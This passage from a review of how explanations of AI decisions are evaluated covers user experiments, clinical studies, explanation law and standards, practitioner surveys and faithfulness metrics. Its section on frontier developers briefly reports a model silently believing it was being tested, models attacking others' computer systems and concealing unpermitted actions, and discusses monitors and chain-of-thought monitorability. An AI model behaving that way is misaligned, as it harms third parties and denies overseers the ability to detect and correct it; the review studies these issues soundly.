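The same change in behaviour can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the model is right. These explanations would raise accuracy from 88.5% to about 92% if the model were right 95% of the time, but lower it from 75% to 67.5% if the model were right half the time. An explanation that merely makes people more likely to accept the model's answers will seem to help whenever the model is accurate enough.

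### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 students about two classifiers. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the model's outputs, saw explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. In the forward test, the explanations were for other examples, so they couldn't give away the answer. In the counterfactual test, the students saw an explanation for one input and predicted the output for an edited version. The model was wrong as often as it was right on the original inputs, so students couldn't predict its outputs just by giving the true answer.

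The paper compared five kinds of explanation, and only two of its 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10 points, from 63%. With 20 comparisons, chance would produce about one such result. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also have contributed. But most of the estimates were uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the other methods may have had benefits that the experiment was too small to detect.

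In one case where the explanation failed, the model rated a review positive, and the explanation named a single word, "bittersweet", as enough for that rating. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, and the model rated it negative. The explanation described only what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help with the edited review.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings were therefore, at best, a weak guide to which explanations helped.

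### Noticing a model's mistakes

In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. The participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the weight the model gave to each feature.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights had the information to work out why, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the output.

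Two follow-up experiments suggest that the problem was attention. In one, participants estimated every price before they were shown the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Stated confidence was again a poor guide to behavior. In the first experiment, people said they had more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed both equally closely.

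### Deciding better together than alone

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that earlier studies finding explanations helpful were flawed because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations 75%. Any explanation that led people to agree with the AI more often would have raised accuracy, though using the AI alone would have raised it more.

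The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The control group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. For beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI alone, 89% for people shown the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example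 above. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

### Whether easier tests predict real decisions

Because decision experiments are expensive, many researchers instead ask people to predict the model's output or to rate its explanations. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these substitutes give the same results as decision experiments. Participants saw photographs of meals with a simulated AI's advice on whether the fat content was above a certain level. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people gave their own answer, 65 of them with explanations.

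| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two experiments, and people who made decisions preferred the kind of explanation that was worse for catching errors. Prediction accuracy was 64% for both kinds, so the proxy task did not reveal this difference. The researchers suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. When 11 further participants made decisions while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

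Later work also finds that what people say and what they do are only loosely related. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work in which the perceived quality of explanations correlated closely with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

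### What the meta-analyses found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. It reports effects in standard deviations, so if people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is one percentage point.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
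| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's advice. The added effect of explanations was largest, at 0.28, in the studies with the highest risk of bias. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found no significant gain over AI alone.

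These results are the best available estimate of the average effect on accuracy, but they cover only classification tasks. They also don't separate right advice from wrong, so the average could be near zero even if people relied more on both.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies had conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

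Feedback could plausibly teach people when an explanation is a warning sign. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the positive estimate is based on only 24 results. It also compares the team with its better member, so it doesn't isolate what the explanations contributed. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams outperformed both members, but they did equally well without explanations.

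### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, which increases the risk that their explanations will persuade people to accept wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer. They showed high school graduates eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

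| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68 | 47 | 60 |

The middle column follows from the other two, which the paper reports. People who saw the full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as those who saw arguments on both sides, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that one-sided explanations and full reasoning persuade people without informing them. The two groups did differ in the kind of errors they made. Seeing both sides made people more willing to reject wrong answers, which matters most where accepting one would do serious harm. But each group made only about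 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap of six points could easily be chance, and the finding needs a larger study.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also separates the two kinds of error. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance, so the gain came from accepting more correct advice.

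### Clinical studies

Medicine is the most studied professional setting. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened more than 8,000 papers and found 82 user studies that met their criteria. They included only studies with a working AI model and computer-generated explanations, and excluded those where a person played the part of the AI. They report that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Their table of measured properties lists 23 studies under performance and only two under reliance, defined as willingness to hand control to the machine. Few of these studies can therefore show whether clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

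*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In some studies explanations lowered clinicians' trust, but sometimes this was because they accompanied incorrect advice, which clinicians should trust less.

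*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest positive results, from a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist received 20 real cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

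Part of that second gap may reflect better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The results still favoured including the reasoning after the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. This restriction also removed cases where its advice might have mattered most.

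Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. Listing alternatives, which is normal clinical practice, was not a safeguard here, since radiologists shown the list of five followed a wrong first suggestion in 80% of such cases.

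### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what the control group saw. If the control group had no AI, the measured effect of the explanation includes the benefit of the AI's advice, as the two effects in Haag's meta-analysis show. Control groups that see the advice also differ in whether they see the AI's confidence, which is easy to display and helps people decide when to be careful even without an explanation.

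The effort needed to check an AI's output also matters. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A person who sees four photographs of fries beside a plate of churros can spot the mistake at a glance, but checking a page of physics may be harder than solving the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Longer explanations can take more effort to check, and *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* cites studies in which explanations increased mental effort or slowed people down.

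Experts are better at checking AI output, but wrong output still misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Beginners have the most to gain from an explanation but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. Lay people can still benefit from explanations on a suitable task. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

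The purpose of the explanation also varies. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of its general logic became better judges of their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively. Experiments that attach an explanation to each recommendation would miss this benefit.

### Should human benefit be the final test?

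The argument for testing explanations with people is that explanations exist to be used. Buçinca and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate person and AI together on real tasks, because good results on a component don't guarantee good decisions. The apartment experiments support this view. The visible linear model would have received a perfect score on every test of faithfulness, and only an experiment with people could reveal that displaying its weights made a serious error harder to notice. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, too, people often failed to act on explanations that contained traces of the problem.

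The argument against this approach is that it tests much more than the explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and recommends interfaces that make users stop and ask why the advice might be wrong. Adding such a question could turn a failure into a success without making the explanation any more faithful. A disappointing result is just as ambiguous, because the explanation may have been false, or true but ignored. False explanations can also improve decisions, as in the highlighted punctuation example.

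Explanations also have uses that involve no decision for researchers to score. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the bank's model relied on their postcode, and a developer may want to find the cause of a fault. Both need a true account of the model, and an explanation that improves loan officers' average accuracy could still give them a false one. Measuring whether people make better decisions is the right final test of a claim that explanations improve decisions, provided the control group gets the same advice without explanations and the researchers report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. But it can't replace tests of faithfulness for people who need to know what the model did.

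## What law, standards and everyday practice require of explanations

A rejected loan applicant may have a legal right to an explanation of what the bank's model did. Legislators in the European Union and the United States have created such rights, and standards bodies have published guidance on what makes a good explanation. Several of these texts require explanations to be true but contain much less on how to check whether they are.

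### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment.

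The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

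The word "actually" makes this a demand for faithfulness, and anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model again. But a true counterfactual can still omit what matters most to the applicant. Suppose the model would have approved the applicant with either a higher income or a different address. The company can mention only income and still pass the check.

The Court held that if a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. With enough access, an authority could test whether the model responds to the address.

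The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to test it, but Article 13 does not require them to do the same for the accuracy of explanations.

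Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This matters most where an employee makes the final decision, since the GDPR provision mainly concerns decisions without human involvement. On a narrow reading, though, a bank could comply by saying that its loan officer relied mostly on the system's score, without explaining how the system produced it.

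An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 concerns only decisions based on high-risk systems, so its practical effect also depends on these dates.

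Seth and Sankarapu argue that without standard metrics it will be hard to ensure that systems comply with the Act. They want metrics that resist manipulation, with separate benchmarks for sectors such as healthcare and finance. Their concern about manipulation is reasonable, because Picard and colleagues' results on deletion scores imply that a provider could make its own method look better by choosing what replaces the deleted pixels.

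### What American lenders must tell applicants

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The duty to give reasons is in the Act itself, so a regulator can't abolish that duty by withdrawing guidance.

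The official commentary on Regulation B puts faithfulness before plausibility. The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. If the age of a car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

The commentary also describes how to select the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One acceptable method is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another is to make the same comparison with all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different results:

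| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Repayment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 |

A lender that reports two reasons would give time in the current job and income under the first comparison, but income and repayment history under the second. Both pairs of reasons describe the scoring system correctly, and the lender may choose either comparison. Shapley values depend on a baseline in the same way.

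These comparisons suit systems that add up points for each factor. A neural network has no such points, so a lender using one might use a feature attribution method instead. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of either comparison, but it is unclear how a lender would show this for a model without points.

Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Lenders therefore don't have to work out the direction of an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many attribution methods can't reliably show this direction. But leaving it out makes the notice less useful to someone who wants to know what to change before applying again.

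### NIST's four principles

Credit law covers one kind of decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published principles for AI systems in general. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that any system intended or required to be explainable should meet these conditions:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
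- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reasons for the output or the way the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was built for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principle of explanation accuracy is needed because a system could meet the conditions of explanation and meaningfulness with a clear but false account. Phillips and colleagues describe a form of deception called fairwashing, in which someone builds simple models that approximate an unfair model but are much fairer, and presents them as explanations, hiding the original model's unfairness.

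Knowledge limits concern the system more than its explanations. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird, instead of naming the nearest species and explaining the choice. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to test this, and they leave it out of their survey of evaluation methods.

For the principles of meaningfulness and accuracy, the survey covers many of the tests described in earlier sections, including simulatability, pixel deletion, retraining and comparison with randomised models. It doesn't recommend any of them or set a passing score. This leaves a developer a lot of freedom, because the tests can give conflicting results, as they did for Guided Backprop. The survey also lists human evaluation of explanations as a method for assessing accuracy, but this may measure plausibility instead.

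Phillips and colleagues also ask whether people meet the same principles, and conclude that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. Having to put a judgement into words can make the judgement worse. People are poor at detecting lies when asked directly, but can do better on tasks that reveal their judgement indirectly.

An auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with a judge or a doctor. This is a practical reason to expect more of a model than of a person, although some people argue that AI should only have to be as good as humans and that demanding faithful explanations from it is therefore unfair.

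### How the international standard defines an explanation

In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published more detailed guidance, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It is meant to help organisations comply with rules on explainability, whatever term those rules use for it. The guidance includes evaluation of the explanation component in verification and validation, before deployment, and lists re-evaluation as a later stage of a system's life. It also treats evaluators, auditors and the people subject to a system's decisions as separate groups with their own objectives.

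A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines an explanation as a way of expressing a rationale or a justification so that people can understand it. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system when it made the decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, and need not identify what affected the system. The distinction matters to anyone who buys an AI system because of its explanations.

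Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the applicant also has debts large enough to justify a refusal. Under the draft ISO/IEC definition, a statement about the debts counts as an explanation because it is a justification, even though the debts played no part in the decision. That statement would not satisfy the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles actually applied, or the American rule on lenders' reasons. A company that relied only on the draft definition could therefore give explanations that break the law.

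The draft also defines behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is worth measuring, but it doesn't distinguish a rationale from a justification. If people in certain postcodes also tend to have large debts, a rule about debts could match most of the model's decisions even though the model uses postcodes. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

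An annex to the draft warns about the effects of explanations on people, including confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. The user experiments described in the previous section support several of these warnings.

### A framework for medical devices

Lago and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a more concrete procedure for AI in medical devices. They assess explanations on four criteria:

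- **Consistency:** how much explanations vary between similar inputs.
- **Plausibility:** how close an explanation is to the ground truth, such as the true position of a lesion.
- **Fidelity:** how well it matches the model's internal mechanisms.
- **Usefulness:** how it affects people's performance on the task.

The results go on a scorecard that accompanies the device and describes its explanation method. A hospital could then see, for example, that a developer had tested consistency but not usefulness.

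Lago and colleagues tried the framework on a model that detects breast lesions in synthetic mammograms, comparing heatmaps from two methods. Ablation-CAM sets the model's internal feature maps to zero one at a time and gives more weight to those whose removal most lowers the score for the answer being explained. Eigen-CAM highlights the main pattern in the feature maps without using any answer's score. It could therefore highlight a prominent lesion whether or not the lesion led to the model's answer. Such a heatmap would do well on plausibility, so fidelity needs a separate test.

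Synthetic images make plausibility easier to measure because their makers know exactly where each lesion is. However, "ground truth" here means the correct answer to a medical question, not the information the model used.

The case study tested consistency, plausibility and fidelity, but not usefulness, which can only be tested in an experiment with people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, show why this matters with the example of a heatmap that may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found, but not help with the diagnosis or with what to do next. Such a heatmap could score well on the other three criteria without changing any patient's treatment.

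### What researchers test

Moshkovitz and colleagues also measured how often researchers run such tests. They examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

| What the paper claimed or included | Share of papers |
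|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 77% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A user study | 11% |
| A formal definition of an explainability objective | 11% |

These figures are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If Gemini had a 12% false-positive rate on papers without a user study, the reported figure would be about 11% even if hardly any paper had one. User studies are fairly easy to recognise, so the error rate for that question is probably lower, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm this. The 56% is the share of papers that claimed to test faithfulness, regardless of how good the test was.

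Suh and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers they collected using keywords related to explainability, only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of these (0.7% of the total) reported a human study.

Their figure is probably too low, because a keyword search misses papers that describe their experiments in other words. Many of the papers may also have used an existing explanation method without claiming to improve it. Nauta and colleagues reviewed only papers that introduced a method, and found that a fifth of them included such a test. The best estimate depends on which papers ought to include one, but by any of these counts most papers don't.

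### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, asking each about a recent project. Feature attribution was by far the most common kind of method, with 24 users, but only 18% of the conference papers were about it. Another 31% were about concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs.

The 24 users of feature attribution named 16 techniques. Of the 34 respondents, 18 cited ease of use or good documentation as a reason for choosing a method, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research. The table shows how they checked the explanations. Respondents could give more than one answer.

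| Check | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks | 13 |
| Used quantitative metrics | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, mainly tests plausibility. When asked about difficulties, 15 respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 13 said they had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

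Even so, 26 of the 34 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. But some of the benefit may be real, because 18 respondents used explanations to debug models, and a developer who follows a false explanation will often find out when the fix doesn't remove the bug. The 20 respondents who wanted explanations to increase trust have no comparable check, because a false explanation can increase trust just as well as a true one.

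Only three respondents mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal. The survey is small and doesn't represent any industry, but it gives little sign that people use or test explanations because of the law.

### Whether new methods should wait for better tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. Deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later, but they argue that it had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has no such signal. This is largely right, although some narrower questions do have one. For example, researchers can measure whether a method finds a planted circuit or predicts the effect of an edit.

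One proposal is to treat every automated metric as a hypothesis about which explanations help people do a particular task. Before a hospital uses deletion scores to choose a heatmap method, researchers would check whether radiologists perform better with heatmaps that have better deletion scores. If they do, the hospital can use the score in place of further experiments. If they don't, the score may still be informative about the model, but it is a poor guide to what helps radiologists.

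This proposal suits explanations meant to improve decisions, but works less well for those owed to a rejected loan applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't fully solve the problem of connecting explanations to a model's internals. They also reject a single benchmark for all purposes, because goals and audiences differ. A common measure would be easier for regulators to enforce, but explanations could score well on it without helping the people who receive them.

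Most survey respondents chose their methods for convenience, and many didn't know how to check quality, so they may have ignored existing metrics because they knew little about them. Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. That inference goes too far, since the survey figures fit the simpler reason equally well.

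### How frontier developers use interpretability

Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to help users, not research on model internals for its own sake. But teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that study internals have also begun to judge more of their work by its practical results.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now chooses problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for problems that researchers can't yet test directly. For instance, finding a behaviour that someone has planted in a model could serve as a proxy for finding one that arose by accident. In a talk about the change,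 Nanda also emphasised working on safety problems in today's models.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's chain of thought, and to design new ones only when these have failed. Results from CHIVE and AuditBench support this advice, since tools for reading activations did no better overall than simpler methods on either.

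Proxy tasks give researchers the clear signal of progress that Moshkovitz and colleagues find missing, but they measure usefulness, so a method can do well on them without describing the model accurately. A proxy task can also differ from the real problem in important ways, as auditing games on narrowly trained models do.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining networks has proved difficult, while turning their internal activity into text is proving more practical.

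One reason for the change is that developers may be losing an easier source of evidence. Many safety checks depend on reading what a model writes, including its chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more reasoning internally, reading their activations becomes more valuable, even with imperfect tools.

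Anthropic's monitors for deployed models now rely partly on tools that describe internal activity in words. Lindsey states that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can still be useful if some of its descriptions are wrong, provided that people check what it flags. If 100 of a million conversations involved serious misbehaviour, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, and would miss 10 real cases. Those flags could be a good starting point for further checks but a poor basis for automatic action.

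Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used natural-language autoencoders to audit the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report cases where the autoencoders' descriptions of Claude's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They then looked for support from independent methods. This was sensible because the autoencoders' training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

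Lindsey's team also investigates real incidents, including cases where Claude attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. The investigators often need to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation led to the decision. Unlike in an auditing game, nobody planted the cause, so they can't look up the right answer. They can test a proposed cause by changing it and running the model again, but only if they can recreate the situation closely enough for the behaviour to recur.

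## Whether the different tests agree

A bank or hospital that wants to check its explanations has dozens of tests to choose from. The choice matters because the tests don't all measure the same thing. Researchers have studied agreement between tests most closely for measures of faithfulness, where even tests of the same kind often disagree.

### Consistency checks borrowed from psychology

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary network, so researchers can't directly check whether a measure of faithfulness is accurate. Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, so they check, among other things, whether a test gives consistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked the consistency of three removal measures. Two are versions of AOPC (the average drop in score), one removing the most relevant pixels first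 and the other the least relevant. The third is a form of faithfulness correlation that changes one pixel at a time. They used these measures to score four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs.

They first asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

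An alpha of 1 means the order is always the same, and 0 means it is random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. A low alpha means that a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its heatmap for a particular image is faithful. It doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, because one method might really be better on frogs and another on trucks.

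The measures also disagreed with each other. Removing the most relevant pixels first favoured SHAP or gradient times input, depending on what replaced the pixels. Removing the least relevant first put the edge detector among the best, although it ignores the network. For SHAP, scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high score is good on one measure and bad on the other, so the two tended to disagree about which images SHAP explained well. This is probably because the network's score drops quickly for some images whichever pixels are removed. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network, and they present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

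Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested ten measures of explanation quality with a broader check called MetaQuantus. They added noise to the images or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the network's answer, a measure's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the answer, the scores should both change and get worse. MetaQuantus averages the results of these four checks into a score from 0 to 1.

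On ImageNet, the ten measures averaged between 0.48 and 0.70. A useless measure that gave every explanation the same score would average 0.5, because it would pass both checks with weak noise and fail both with strong noise. Faithfulness correlation had the lowest result. After weak noise, it gave an explanation method the same rank as before only about a third of the time, which is no better than chance with three methods. Sampling error may be part of the problem, since the measure relies on randomly chosen sets of pixels. Pixel flipping, a deletion test, gave the same rank about 71% of the time.

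Hedström and colleagues also found that measures in the same category, such as faithfulness or robustness, tend to do well and badly on the same checks. They contrast this with the weak correlations that Tomsett and colleagues reported. But the two findings are compatible, because two measures can be equally stable and still give different explanations the best scores.

### Whether a measure prefers the better explanation

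A measure can also be consistently wrong. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) therefore introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. They paired explanations from methods such as LIME with random scores for the same text, and assumed that the random ones were less faithful. The table gives average results on three text datasets for the language model BERT.

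| Measure | Preferred the real explanation (%) |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 |
| Correlation between attributions and the score as words are added | 73.3 |
| Share of words to remove before the answer changes | 67.6 |
| Correlation between attributions and the score as words are removed | 66.9 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1 |

The last result is so low because ties count as failures to prefer the real explanation. Removing one word rarely changes the answer, so both explanations usually get the same score.

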